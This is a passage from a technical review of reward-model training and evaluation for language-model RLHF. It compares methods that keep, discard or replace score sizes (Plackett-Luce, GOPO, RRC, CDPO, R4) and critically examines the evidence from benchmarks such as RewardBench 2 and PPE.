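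Training then looks for scores that make this ranking probable. For a group of k comparisons, let s₁ be the score gap between the chosen and rejected answers in the strongest comparison, s₂ the gap in the next, and so on. The probability of the ranking is

$$P=\prod_{j=1}^{k}\frac{e^{s_j}}{1+\sum_{i=j}^{k}e^{s_i}}.$$

This is the Plackett-Luce model, which builds a ranking by drawing one item at a time, with higher-scoring items more likely to be drawn first. The 1 in the denominator stands for an imaginary comparison that has a gap of 0 and is always ranked last. Ranking it last pushes every real gap above 0, so the chosen answer has to score higher than the rejected one. If the group has only one comparison, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

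Suppose a rater picks A over C in 1.2 seconds, B over C in 1.7 seconds and A over B in 2.3 seconds, and that faster choices reflect stronger preferences. If A, B and C score 2, 1 and −1, the score gaps in these comparisons are 3, 2 and 1, and this ranking of the comparisons by speed has a probability of 31%. Scores of 2, −0.9 and −1 put the answers in the same order but make the gap from A to B larger than the gap from B to C, and the probability falls to 3%. Scores of 2, 1.9 and −50 give 28%, so the order of three response times is only weak evidence against them. Ruling out such scores takes many more comparisons, with answers that fall between the others.

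### Agreement, stated strength and response time

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the three signals on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers judged 10,461 pairs of answers. Every pair has four annotations, two of them from people with a graduate degree in a relevant field. Annotators said whether their preference was clear or slight, and the dataset records how long they took.

To imitate ordinary data collection, the team drew one of the four annotations at random as the training label for each pair and dropped ties. They trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and repeated everything with 30 random seeds, each using a different split into training and test data. They mainly measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, whose prompts and answers don't come from MultiPref.

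| Signal | RewardBench 2 | Original RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary Bradley-Terry training) | 52.6% | 78.4% |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% | 80.0% |
| Stated strength | 53.2% | 79.2% |
| Response time | 47.2% | 74.0% |
| Random order | 47.7% | 76.3% |

Agreement added 3.0 points on RewardBench 2. To calculate it, the team counted a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as a half, subtracted the votes for the other answer and divided by four. Three clear votes for A and one slight vote for B give (3 − 0.5)/4, or 0.625. The score combines four people's choices and how strong they said each preference was, while ordinary training used one choice. The extra information alone doesn't seem to explain the gain, because using the same scores as target probabilities in Bradley-Terry training added only 0.5 points (p = 0.31).

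Measuring agreement takes many extra annotations if developers don't already collect them. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the agreement method matched the final score of ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs, but needed 2.8 times as many annotations because each pair was labeled four times. With 30% of the pairs, and so slightly more annotations than ordinary training used on all of them, the agreement method scored only 41.2%. A developer starting with no annotations would have done better to label more pairs once each. The agreement method makes more sense for developers who already collect several annotations per pair to control quality, or who have run out of useful new pairs. Ordinary training improved little after 80% of the MultiPref pairs, so more pairs of the same kind might not have helped much.

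Agreement among raters gives an estimate of the choice rate, or how often people choose one response over the other, which a single judgement per pair can't give. It doesn't measure how strongly any one person feels. Four raters can be unanimous about a trivial mistake and split evenly on a political answer that all four feel strongly about.

Stated strength added 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). But the test was weak, because with only two labels, "clear" and "slight," a ranking could contain at most two comparisons, and a third of the comparisons had no partner with a different label. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues found a larger gain from stated strength, 1.2 points on the original RewardBench, but their labels had three levels and averaged three raters' reports. When two raters call A much better and one calls it only slightly better, the pair's strength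 is recorded as 2 instead of 3. Some of that gain may therefore come from pooling several raters' reports rather than from any one rater's sense of strength.

Response time did no better than a random order and about 5 points worse than no signal. Faster choices went with slightly stronger agreement: the correlation between response time and agreement was −0.05 across the dataset and −0.08 within individual annotators. Longer texts took more time (a correlation of 0.47), but grouping texts by length didn't make response time more useful.

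This is good evidence against using MultiPref's response times, but not against response times in general. The recorded time covered the whole form, on which annotators also judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and justified their choices. Someone who knew at once that A was better might still have spent a minute explaining why. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest trying the method on data from simpler forms, where the recorded time would end when the rater chose.

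## Training runs that keep, discard or replace score sizes

Reinforcement learning needs a number for every answer the policy writes. Developers can use the reward model's scores as they are, keep only their order, or replace them with numbers from another source, such as new comparisons or prices. Discarding or replacing the score sizes seemed to help in recent experiments, but few of them changed only one thing at a time.

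### From scores to updates

Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead of PPO. The policy writes a group of G answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and GRPO turns each score r into an advantage:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero. The KL penalty still applies.

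Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, argue that a reward model trained on comparisons is better at ordering answers than at measuring the gaps between them. Their method, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization, therefore uses only each answer's rank ρ, which is 1 for the highest score in the group and G for the lowest:

$$A_i^{\text{GOPO}} = 2 - \frac{4(\rho_i-1)}{G-1}.$$

The advantages run from 2 to −2 in equal steps, whatever the scores were. The table shows the results of both formulas for four answers, three of which have nearly the same score.

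| Score | GRPO advantage | GOPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0.64 | 2 |
| 4.9 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 4.8 | 0.52 | −0.67 |
| 1.0 | −1.73 | −2 |

GRPO makes the answer that scores 4.8 more likely because its score is well above the group's average, while GOPO makes it less likely because two of the other three answers score higher. The answer that scores 1.0 accounts for 75% of the sum of squared advantages under GRPO and 45% under GOPO. GRPO therefore mostly trains the policy to avoid the bad answer, whereas GOPO also trains it to distinguish between the three good ones. This is useful if the reward model has understated real differences between those three, which GRPO would make little use of, but it amounts to training on noise if they are about equally good.

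GRPO itself discards a good deal of size information. Adding a constant to a group's scores, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged, so the scores 5.00, 4.99, 4.98 and 4.60 would give the same GRPO column as the table. GRPO keeps only the ratios between gaps within a prompt, so the advantages don't reflect whether one prompt has more at stake than another. Dividing by the standard deviation also limits the effect of a badly mistaken score. In a group of 8, no advantage can exceed √7, or about 2.65, which isn't far above GOPO's maximum of 2. But when one score is far enough above the rest to approach that limit, the other seven answers all get advantages close to −0.38, which nearly erases the differences between them.

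GOPO's formula is equivalent to 4w − 2, where w is the share of the other answers in the group that an answer beats. Training on ranks therefore favours answers that usually beat the others, even if their average score is lower. Suppose the policy can open its reply cautiously, which always leads to a score of 5, or boldly, which leads to a score of 5.1 in 70% of cases and −10 in the other 30%. Bold answers beat cautious ones 70% of the time, so GOPO makes the bold opening more common. But bold answers average only 0.57, so GRPO on balance makes that opening rarer. Discarding the score sizes does harm here if the reward model's −10 correctly marks an answer that could injure someone.

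### Training on ranks alone

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 language models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summarising posts, open-ended chat and following instructions. Each training step used 128 prompts with 8 answers each. For the summarising and chat tasks, GPT-5 compared an answer from the GOPO policy with one from the GRPO policy at the same training step. It picked the better answer on each of five criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness, and the answer that won most of the criteria won the comparison.

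GOPO's win rates lay mostly between 0.5 and 0.6, and averaged 0.54 at the final training steps. They ranged from 0.46 to 0.62 over 168 combinations of model, task, training step and sampling temperature (which sets how random the answers are). Choi and colleagues write that a GOPO policy is guaranteed to tie with or beat its GRPO counterpart whenever training stops, but this is too strong, because 22 of the 168 win rates were below 0.5. The advantage was clearest in summarising, where the win rates of the 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter models never fell below 0.5.

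GOPO also raised the reward model's average score faster than GRPO did, even though it didn't use the score sizes that make up that average. It matched GRPO's best score on held-out prompts in about half as many steps. At that point its answers were about as good as the fully trained GRPO policy's, with win rates of 0.50 to 0.53.

The trouble with this comparison is that rank advantages are also bigger. The mean square of GRPO's advantages within a group is always 1. For GOPO it is

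$$\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)},$$

which is about 1.7 for groups of 8, so a typical advantage is about 1.3 times as large. Choi and colleagues derive this formula themselves and connect it to larger updates. They also report that GOPO policies drift away from the starting model faster.

Larger updates could speed up learning even if ranks were no better than scores. Optimisers such as Adam adapt to the overall size of the gradient, which would cancel part of the effect. But the KL penalty doesn't grow with the advantages, so it restrains a GOPO policy less. Multiplying every advantage by 1.3 changes the balance between the advantages and the penalty about as much as cutting the penalty's weight by a quarter.

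Choi and colleagues report no control that rules out larger updates as the reason for GOPO's lead. The obvious control would be to shrink the rank advantages until their mean square is 1, so that in groups of 8 they run from 1.53 to −1.53. Another would be to give GRPO a correspondingly weaker penalty. The researchers compared the two policies after equal numbers of steps rather than at equal drift, and they stopped training the larger models once the GOPO policy had drifted a set distance, when the GRPO policy had probably drifted less. GOPO also reached the same score in half the steps, as one would expect from larger updates. The runs show that a policy can learn well without score sizes, but not how much of GOPO's lead comes from discarding them.

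### Gaps built from comparisons

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, also distrust a reward model's raw numbers, but they hold that a good reward for training should preserve more than the order of the answers. Its gaps should also be proportional to the true differences in quality. They assume that each answer has a true quality q and that the reward is an affine transformation of it, r = bq + d with b positive. GRPO then gives exactly the advantages it would give with q itself. If the reward distorted quality unequally, some answers would get too large a share of the update.

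Generative reward models are language models that read two answers and write which is better, often after some reasoning. Developers usually score an answer by the probability the model gives to preferring it over a reference answer. This works poorly when the model reasons first, because by the end it gives nearly all the probability to one answer. In a related design, where the model judged one answer at a time, 42.3% of the probabilities were below 0.1 and 46.0% were above 0.9. Many answers of different quality therefore get practically the same score.

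RRC, short for ranking-based reward construction, asks the model only for comparisons. One version, self-competitive ranking, works as follows:

1. The policy writes 8 answers to a prompt.
2. The reward model compares all 28 pairs. It can judge each pair several times, with the majority deciding.
3. If the results contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, the algorithm accepts the best-supported comparisons first and drops any that contradict them.
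4. Each answer's reward is 0.1 times the number of answers ranked below it.

The other version, anchor-guided ranking, compares each new answer with a fixed set of 8 "anchor" answers that a reference policy generated before training. The reward is 0.1 times the number of anchors the new answer beats.

Self-competitive ranking always gives the 8 ordered answers rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.7. Wang and colleagues say that both versions produce gaps that reflect quality, which is hard to accept for this one. If the four scores from the table were true quality, the step from 1.0 to 4.8 would earn the same extra reward as the step from 4.9 to 5.0. GRPO then standardises these rewards, so if no other reward is added, the advantages are GOPO's ranks scaled to a mean square of 1.

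Anchors can produce unequal gaps between rewards. If the 8 anchors have qualities of 0.5, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4 and 4.5, the three good answers beat all of them and get 0.8 each, while the bad answer beats one and gets 0.1. The resulting GRPO advantages are 0.58 three times and −1.73, close to those from the true qualities. But the rewards still depend only on how the new answers and anchors are ordered, so changing the bad answer's quality from 1.0 to 0.6 or 1.4 has no effect. The gap between two answers' rewards depends on the number of anchors between them, so it is proportional to the difference in quality only if the anchors are evenly spread. Once a policy has improved so much that all its answers beat every anchor, the rewards are equal and the GRPO advantages are all zero, which leaves no training signal.

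In the main experiments, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on 40,500 human preferences, then used those reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO. The table gives the Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the Llama model's answers against those of a GPT-4 model. The reward models used for these results also had 8 billion parameters. In one set of runs, the Llama model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

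| Source of the reward | Policy reasons first | Policy answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4% | 23.7% |
| Ordinary reward model's scores | 33.2% | 30.1% |
| Generative model's probabilities | 35.8% | 32.3% |
| Self-competitive ranking | 38.7% | 34.6% |
| Anchor-guided ranking | 39.4% | 35.2% |
| Anchor-guided ranking, 8 votes per comparison | 41.3% | 34.8% |

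Rewards built from rankings did better than probabilities from the same generative model, and the pattern was similar with a Qwen policy. With the smaller reward model and equal numbers of questions, self-competitive ranking reached 36.4% and anchors 35.8%, compared with 32.8% for a majority vote against the single reference answer and 30.1% for averaged probabilities. The improvement therefore doesn't seem to come simply from asking the reward model more questions.

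Those results support comparing an answer with several different rivals, which can place it more precisely than repeated comparisons with one. They are much weaker evidence on whether gaps should track quality. The version with equal steps scored within a point of the version with unequal steps, and with 805 prompts in AlpacaEval 2, chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.7 points. To isolate the gaps, one could convert the anchor rewards to evenly spaced ranks, keep everything else the same and see whether the policy gets worse, but Wang and colleagues report no such run.

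They also recommend anchors as the version that takes less computation, because n anchors and m answers need m × n comparisons, instead of the m(m − 1)/2 needed for self-competitive ranking. That is fewer only if there are fewer than (m − 1)/2 anchors. With 8 anchors and 8 answers, the anchor version takes 64 comparisons, against 28 for self-competitive ranking. The anchor runs were still faster, at 10.6 hours against 13.2, so something other than the number of comparisons must have determined the time.

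### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Razin and colleagues proved that low reward variance slows training, however accurate the reward model is. This is the variance of the scores over the answers the current policy is likely to write. A monotone transformation of the scores can change the variance without affecting accuracy.

Suppose scores must lie between −1 and 1, and the policy produces each of two answers about half the time. It almost never produces a third, which scores −1. If the two common answers score 1 and 0, the variance of the scores is about 0.25. If they score 1 and 0.9, the order of all three answers is the same, but the variance is about 0.0025. Shifting probability between the two common answers now hardly changes the average score, so the gradient used to update the policy is close to zero.

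A small gradient at the start wouldn't matter much if it grew quickly. Razin and colleagues prove that it can't when the variance is low. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$(\text{average reward variance})^{-1/3}.$$

Cutting the variance by a factor of 100, as in the example, multiplies this lower bound by about 4.6. The bound holds for both the true reward and the reward model's score.

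Another theorem compares two extreme reward models, using a simplified policy that stores a separate adjustable number for each answer. One reward model ranks every pair correctly but gives almost equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to write, and training with it can take arbitrarily long. The other ranks almost every pair wrongly but gives one good answer a much higher score than anything else. The policy quickly learns to write that answer, which raises its true reward.

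Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward so that they could measure accuracy exactly. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers from the policy and answers from an existing dataset. They also made a version of the true reward that kept every ranking but shrank the gaps between scores. After putting all the rewards on one overall scale, they used each to train Pythia-2.8B.

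| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Learned only from the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned only from the existing dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with squeezed gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate learned reward models did. During the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one learned reward model did better than the true reward. With longer training, the gains from learned reward models levelled off sooner, and the policy's true reward could start to fall as the policy exploited their errors.

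After one epoch, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy (over both kinds of answers) predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from a handful of rewards, one of which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate and slow. As they point out, the negative correlation therefore doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful in general.

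A wide spread of scores doesn't show that the gaps between them are right. In one experiment, the public reward model RM-Gemma-2B gave scores with the highest variance for every policy tested. Policies trained with it gained the most by its own scores, but their true reward didn't rise to match because the model was inaccurate. The useful spread also depends on the policy, since a reward model may separate one language model's typical answers well and another's hardly at all.

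These runs used RLOO, which compares each answer's score with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide, so it would give the two common answers in the example the same advantages whether they scored 1 and 0 or 1 and 0.9, and so would GOPO. Low variance should therefore be less of a problem for both methods. But with either one, a prompt whose answers differ only by noise in the reward model changes the policy as much as a prompt whose answers differ a great deal.

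### Training on prices

Whitfill and Slocum replaced the sizes a reward model infers with sizes that people state. Their version of DPO, called cardinal DPO or CDPO, uses the price w that a labeler put on getting the better answer instead of the worse one:

$$\text{loss}_{\text{CDPO}} = \left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{better}}|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{better}}|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{worse}}|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{worse}}|x)} - w\right)^2.$$

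The first two terms are the score gap that the policy implies. Training moves this gap toward a target set for each pair, such as 0.1 for one pair and 3 for another, and stops when it gets there. Ordinary DPO would keep widening the gap for both pairs.

#### Choosing between two models

For a direct test, Whitfill and Slocum used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that a person could judge between whole models. Labelers chose the better answer to each prompt, named prices, and then said which model they preferred overall. DPO and CDPO each adjusted only the share of each model in a mixture of the two. A method was correct if it gave more weight to a model the labeler liked at least as much as the other.

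With one number to adjust, the mixture implies the same score gap on all three prompts. DPO therefore favours the model that won more prompts, and CDPO favours the model whose wins have the higher total price. If a labeler would pay 10 cents for each of model 1's two wins and a dollar for model 2's one win, DPO favours model 1 and CDPO favours model 2.

CDPO was correct in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%. The whole difference comes from the 48 cases in which they disagreed, where CDPO was correct 44 times and DPO 16 times. Those counts add up to 60, which is 12 more than the number of disagreements, so both must have counted as correct in 12 cases because the labeler had no preference. In the other 36, CDPO matched the labeler 32 times and DPO 4 times.

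This result is good evidence that stated prices contain information about trade-offs that three separate choices don't. The squared loss can't explain the result, because with equal prices CDPO would also have favoured the model that won more prompts. But the same people named the prices and then judged the models, so some may have judged by adding up their own prices. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several designs and expanded the one that looked promising, which could inflate the result if the pilot data are among the 401 cases. The experiment didn't require a network to generalise from one prompt to another, so it tests the prices much more than it tests training.

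#### Simulated prices

For a full training run, Whitfill and Slocum treated a reward model's scores as the true reward and used them to label pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. They trained Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, with CDPO on the exact difference in reward for each pair, and separately with DPO on only which answer was better. They then scored new answers from both trained models with the same reward model.

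CDPO improved the average reward about 50% more than DPO did, and it had improved it more after 2,000 steps than DPO had after 14,000. On held-out pairs, the two methods ranked answers about equally well when the true gap between them was small, and CDPO ranked them better when the gap was large.

Whitfill and Slocum conclude that cardinal data would be worth collecting even if it meant having only a tenth as much data. Their figures support a seventh, and only if people could state the strength of their preferences without error. If a person values the same improvement at 20 cents one day and 50 the next, those answers give much less information than an exact difference would. The comparison also puts DPO at a disadvantage because the simulated rater makes none of the mistakes that could reveal the sizes of gaps.

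#### Real prices

The last experiment repeated the training with the human prices in CardinalPrefs. Whitfill and Slocum checked how often each trained policy's implied scores ranked held-out pairs correctly. They also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rate how important the difference within each pair was and judge whether it concerned substance or style.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
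| The same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by Claude's importance rating | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Whitfill and Slocum read the table as a shift of effort from style to substance, which is what prices should produce if labelers pay more for substance. Most rows move in that direction. But on pairs that differ in substance, both methods ranked fewer than half correctly, which is worse than guessing. DPO's lead on style may not mean much either, because Whitfill and Slocum don't report the number of style pairs, and the percentages would fit as few as 9, with 6 correct for DPO and 5 for CDPO. The rise on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, is large as a proportion but only 2.1 points.

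The choice of β made more difference than the choice of method. The main runs used 0.1. With 0.01, CDPO ranked 65.0% of pairs correctly and DPO 50.0%. With 0.25, both ranked 34.0% correctly. CDPO doesn't look robust, since changing one setting took it from 65% to 34%, but Whitfill and Slocum take it as a sign of robustness that CDPO never did worse than DPO on these measures. A score as far below chance as 34% also suggests that something went wrong in the training or the test.

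In both the simulated and real-data runs, CDPO also differed from DPO in its loss. A squared loss gives every pair a target, so it doesn't push the policy to keep widening gaps it has already learned. This could help even if the prices carried no useful information. Training with the squared loss and one fixed price for all pairs would separate the effect of the loss from that of the prices, but Whitfill and Slocum don't report such a run.

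Prices may also be less useful in reinforcement learning than in DPO. A reward model trained on them could learn that a medical question has ten times as much at stake as a question about wording. If a developer then used GRPO, which divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, that difference would be removed and both questions would influence the policy equally.

### Ratings as ordered categories

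*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) presents R4, a method for training agents that control simulated robots. People rate recordings of an agent on a scale such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", and R4 uses only the order of the ratings because the steps between them may be unequal. At every training step, R4 takes one recording from each rating category, adds up the rewards that the reward model predicts for it, and ranks the recordings by these totals. The loss is the mean squared difference between the predicted ranks and the human categories.

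If the predicted totals for a bad, a neutral and a good recording are 10, 40 and 25, their ranks are 0, 2 and 1 instead of 0, 1 and 2, and the loss is (0 + 1 + 1)/3, or 0.67. Totals of 10, 25 and 40 give a loss of 0, and so do totals of 10, 11 and 400, because both sets are in the right order. R4 uses a smooth approximation of the ranks, since real ranks change in jumps and give training no gradient. An earlier method, rating-based reinforcement learning, instead pulls all recordings in a category towards the same total, which can rule out the reward the person had in mind.

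Kharyal and colleagues prove that, if people rate without errors and the model can represent their true reward, the rewards that minimise the loss are exactly those that put the categories in the right order. This implies that the ratings do not determine the score sizes, which must therefore come from the network and its training. These sizes affect what the agent learns, because it maximises the predicted total reward.

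With simulated ratings, agents learned significantly faster with R4 than with any of four other methods on three of six tasks, and reached higher final returns on four of the six. In a study with 8 people, who each rated 100 recordings on one or both of two tasks, R4 also beat the earlier rating method. Participants chose how many rating categories to use, from 4 to 12, which would be awkward for a method that needs fixed boundaries between categories. The results come from robot tasks with a known goal and may not carry over to language.

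In a related approach for text, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* has the model give each answer a probability for each of several ordered quality levels instead of one score. Suppose answer A has an even chance of being at level 1 or level 3, and answer B is certainly at level 2. A single score would hide the model's uncertainty about A. The probabilities show that A is as likely to be better than B as to be worse, without assuming anything about the distances between levels. But reinforcement learning still needs a single number. Averaging makes A and B equal if the levels count as 1, 2 and 3, but puts A ahead if the top level counts as 4.

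## Benchmark accuracy and the failures of ranking

Discarding score sizes helps only if the reward model puts answers in the right order. Developers usually check this by measuring ranking accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts whose answers already carry labels. *RewardBench* (2024), from the research institute Ai2, has one chosen and one rejected answer per prompt. Other benchmarks set one good answer against several bad ones. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives a definition of ranking accuracy that covers both designs:

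$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{S}\mathbf{1}\big[r(x,y^+)>\max_k r(x,y_k^-)\big],$$

where S is the set of test items, y⁺ is the good answer, the y⁻ are the bad ones, and the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.

Applying a monotone transformation to the scores keeps the highest score in each item the highest, so it can't change accuracy, even if the transformation differs for each prompt. Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, whether the reward model ranks two nearly equal answers in the wrong order or ranks a dangerous answer above a safe one.

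### From benchmark scores to trained models

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether benchmark scores predict the quality of the policies that reward models train. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), contains 16,038 human votes between answers from 20 language models, and 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each that a program can mark right or wrong. The test went as follows:

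1. They selected nine general-purpose reward models that did well on RewardBench.
2. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and every reward model scored them all.
3. For each reward model, they paired the top-scoring answer to each prompt with the answer at a randomly drawn rank, using the same draws for all nine.
4. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of pairs with DPO.
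5. Users of Chatbot Arena compared answers from these policies and three untrained models without knowing which model wrote which, and cast 12,190 votes.

The policies' Arena scores ranged from 1172 to 1216. On the site's usual scale, users would prefer the best policy's answer to the worst's about 56% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 1178 without the extra training, so four of the nine reward models brought no measurable improvement.

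Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the Arena scores, and found that accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor. The scores for hard prompts that Frick, Li and colleagues published with *Preference Proxy Evaluations* give these correlations across the nine reward models:

| Measure on hard prompts | What it tests | Correlation with Arena score |
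|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Picking the preferred answer in each pair | 0.71 |
| Separability | Telling the 20 language models apart with confidence | 0.40 |
| Row-wise Pearson | Matching the models' win rates against one another | 0.33 |
| Confidence agreement | Being right about the models it tells apart | 0.12 |
| Kendall | Putting the 20 models in order | 0.06 |
| Spearman | Putting the 20 models in order | −0.05 |
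| Brier score (lower is better) | Avoiding confident mistakes about the models | −0.06 |

A reward model can rank language models well but single answers badly. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ordered 20 language models almost perfectly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95, but picked the preferred answer in only 57% of pairs. Its mistakes on single answers largely cancel when its scores are averaged over thousands of answers. But in training, each mistake can give the policy a pair with the worse answer marked as better.

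Nine reward models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. If the models were a random sample, an observed correlation of 0.77 would be compatible with a true one anywhere between 0.22 and 0.95. The two Athene reward models, which Frick and several co-authors also built, came first and second, and without them the correlation for accuracy in the table falls from 0.71 to 0.28. Frick and colleagues also looked at 49 combinations of measure and prompt category using only the human votes. With nine data points, chance produces a correlation above 0.67 or below -0.67 about one time in twenty, so the best of the 49 correlations probably overstates the true one.

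The training pairs depended only on the order of each reward model's scores, so the experiment is a fair test of ranking. But it can't show whether accuracy predicts the results of reinforcement learning, where the sizes of the scores also matter.

### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts in six domains. Four test factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and whether an answer stays on topic. A fifth tests whether an answer follows exact instructions, such as avoiding the letter u. In all five, the reward model has to give one good answer a higher score than three bad ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished questions from real users, which makes it less likely that developers have trained on them.

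The sixth domain, Ties, is an exception to the rule that only order counts. Its questions have several correct answers, such as the colours of the rainbow. The reward model has to score every correct answer above every wrong one, and it gets extra credit if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose "red" scores 3, "green" 2 and "brown" 0. The gap is 2 and the spread is 1, so the reward model gets the extra credit. Squaring the scores gives 9, 4 and 0, which keeps the order but loses the extra credit, because the gap is now 4 and the spread 5. Ties has just 102 prompts but makes up a sixth of the final score, because all six domains count equally. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which tests methods for improving language models as judges, leaves out Ties, the only domain that depends on gaps, because its judges pick one best answer from four.

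Reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first version. In the introduction to the RewardBench 2 paper, leading models score below 40% on exact instructions and below 70% on mathematics. The paper's results table, which the team updated after the first release, lists higher scores. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads with 84.1% overall and 66.3% on exact instructions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reaches 89.8% on mathematics.

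The team tested separately how well RewardBench 2 scores predict results in best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, 113 reward models each picked from 16 answers that the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT had written to each question from seven other benchmarks. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of its picks was 0.87. This is strong evidence that the benchmark predicts best-of-n results, but it is not surprising, because both tests mostly depend on which of several answers the reward model scores highest.

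For reinforcement learning, the team trained the same Tulu model with PPO, using 17 of the reward models. Before this training, the model scored 54.1 on the team's set of tasks.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built from Tulu models, with training prompts like those used in PPO | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 deliberately poor ones | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
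| 3 built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| 2 built from Tulu, with different training prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

Across all 17 runs, the correlation between RewardBench 2 score and the result of PPO is 0.72, but it falls to −0.72 without the three poor reward models. The reward model with the highest benchmark score raised the policy from 54.1 to 54.5, while one that scored 23 points lower raised it to 60.2. Among the nine in the first row, the benchmark score made almost no difference. The team recommends applying a top reward model's training recipe to one's own base model instead of using that reward model directly.

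The Llama-based reward models evidently rank the Tulu model's ordinary answers well, since they did better than any of the other 14 at choosing among them in the best-of-16 test. Either they misjudge the unusual answers that appear only during PPO training, or the problem is something other than ranking, such as the sizes of the scores or low reward variance. Repeating the PPO runs with ranks in place of scores would help distinguish these explanations. The team also reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which could hide a policy that improved and then got worse.

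### What a few reward models can show

No later benchmark seems to have solved the problem of predicting training results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow the preferences of individual users. It reports that its ranking of reward models agrees with their results in use, with scores of 0.92 for best-of-n and 0.93 for PPO on NDCG, a measure that gives most weight to the top of a ranking. The Spearman correlations, which weight all places equally, are only 0.26 and 0.37. The reported values are consistent with a comparison of six reward models. Under a common version of NDCG, a ranking that puts the best of six models first and orders the rest at random scores about 0.94 on average, and a random ranking puts the best model first one time in six.

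*R-Align* (2026) found that the accuracy of generative reward models' verdicts on the preference dataset HelpSteer3 correlated at only 0.37 with the quality of the policies they trained. A score that also accounts for the quality of the reasoning correlated at 0.95. However, the accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, a range so narrow that any correlation would be hard to see. The comparison also includes reward models that the team had trained to reason better, and these may differ from the others in other ways. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), which tests six kinds of preference separately, also claims that its scores correlate strongly with results after training.

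Studies like these can refute the rule that a high benchmark score is enough, since a top-scoring reward model trained a poor policy in the RewardBench 2 experiment. They can also show that very inaccurate reward models do harm, but they can't reliably order the good ones. Because the reward models vary in size, base model and training data all at once, the studies also can't show which property made the difference. The squeezed reward that Razin and colleagues built is more informative on that question, since they changed only the gaps between scores and kept every ranking the same.

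### Near-ties, length and style

A reward model is most likely to misorder two answers when they are close in quality. If its estimate of the gap has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, it gets the order wrong 42% of the time when the true gap is 0.2, but only 2% of the time when the gap is 2. In best-of-n, misordering a near-tie does little harm because the user still gets an almost equally good answer. It does more harm in training on evenly spaced ranks.

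Benchmarks can make ranking look easier than it is. For its factual questions, *RewardBench 2* tested both mistakes that language models made unprompted and subtle errors that the models were told to insert. The unprompted mistakes, which are the kind a policy makes in training, were harder for reward models to detect.

Some ranking errors are systematic. PPE includes a baseline, NaiveVerbosityModel, that favours longer answers. On hard prompts it agreed with 59.8% of human votes, a higher rate than three of the nine reward models in the training experiment. On programming problems it picked the correct answer in only 31% of pairs. Learning to favour length can therefore raise a reward model's accuracy on human votes, but it will also cause errors where the longer answer is not the better one.

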